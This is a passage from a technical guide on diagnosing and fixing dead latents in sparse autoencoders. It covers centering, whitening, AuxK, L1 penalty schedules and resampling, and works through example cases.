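| Total dead after centering | close to 0% | still about 75% |

The offset column comes from setting the TopK formula equal to 75%, which gives $C/\gamma = 1.74$, and putting that value into the ReLU formula. The TopK formula is only approximate at such a low $\gamma$, so a measured value of 2 or 3 would also fit.

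The next step is to set $b$ to the geometric median and count the dead latents again. If the dead share falls to 1%, training can begin. Training might also remove an offset this small, but there is no reason to wait for that.

Both causes can occur together. On layer 1 of DINOv3-7B, centering cut the share of dead latents from 74.6% to 23.5%, and whitening removed the rest. Simon and colleagues would whiten the activations in such cases.

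A short run with centering and AuxK is worth trying before whitening, because whitening changes the reconstruction loss unless one reverses it on the output. Centering leaves only dead-by-TopK latents, which AuxK can revive. If the share of dead latents falls close to zero and the reconstruction error keeps falling, whitening may be unnecessary. If the share levels off before then, whitening is the better choice.

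### Case 2: an L1 SAE with 2% dead at first and 60% later

Suppose this SAE has 16,384 latents, so the number of dead ones rises from about 330 (2%) to 9,800 (60%). All of them are dead-by-ReLU, as dead latents in a plain ReLU SAE always are. The ReLU formula gives 2% at a $\gamma$ of about 2.1, so a mild offset could explain the latents that were dead at the start. Centering is still worthwhile, but the other 58 percentage points of dead latents arose during training.

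The first check is to plot the share of dead latents against the training step, together with $\lambda$ and L0. If the share jumps while $\lambda$ is rising, the penalty is the most likely cause. Three short runs from the same initial weights can test this: one with the original settings, one with half the final $\lambda$, and one with a third of the learning rate. Each run only needs to go slightly past the step where the original jump occurred.

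If halving $\lambda$ prevents most of the deaths, the remedy depends on the original run's L0. If the target is 64 and that run had an L0 of 20, the penalty was too strong, and lowering it is enough. If L0 was already near 64, it makes more sense to keep the final $\lambda$ but increase the penalty to that value more slowly, so that decoder vectors have time to align with useful directions. Either way, training should restart from scratch, because lowering $\lambda$ does not give dead latents a gradient.

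If the lower learning rate prevents the deaths instead, the new run should keep that rate and train for longer. If neither change helps, the next possible causes to check are small batches and repeated data.

If the number of dead latents rose slowly, firing frequencies saved before they died can show whether they were already in the ultralow cluster. If 9,000 of the 9,800 dead latents were, reviving them would probably gain little, and deleting them after training is reasonable.

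For latents that still die after these changes, resampling and ghost gradients are both options. Ordinary AuxK with a ReLU would not revive them, because each has a negative pre-activation on every input.

The repaired SAE should then be compared with the original at the same L0. If the dead share falls from 60% to 10% but the error and the number of interpretable latents hardly change, the extra live latents are probably duplicates or nearly silent. A smaller dictionary would then work as well with less compute.
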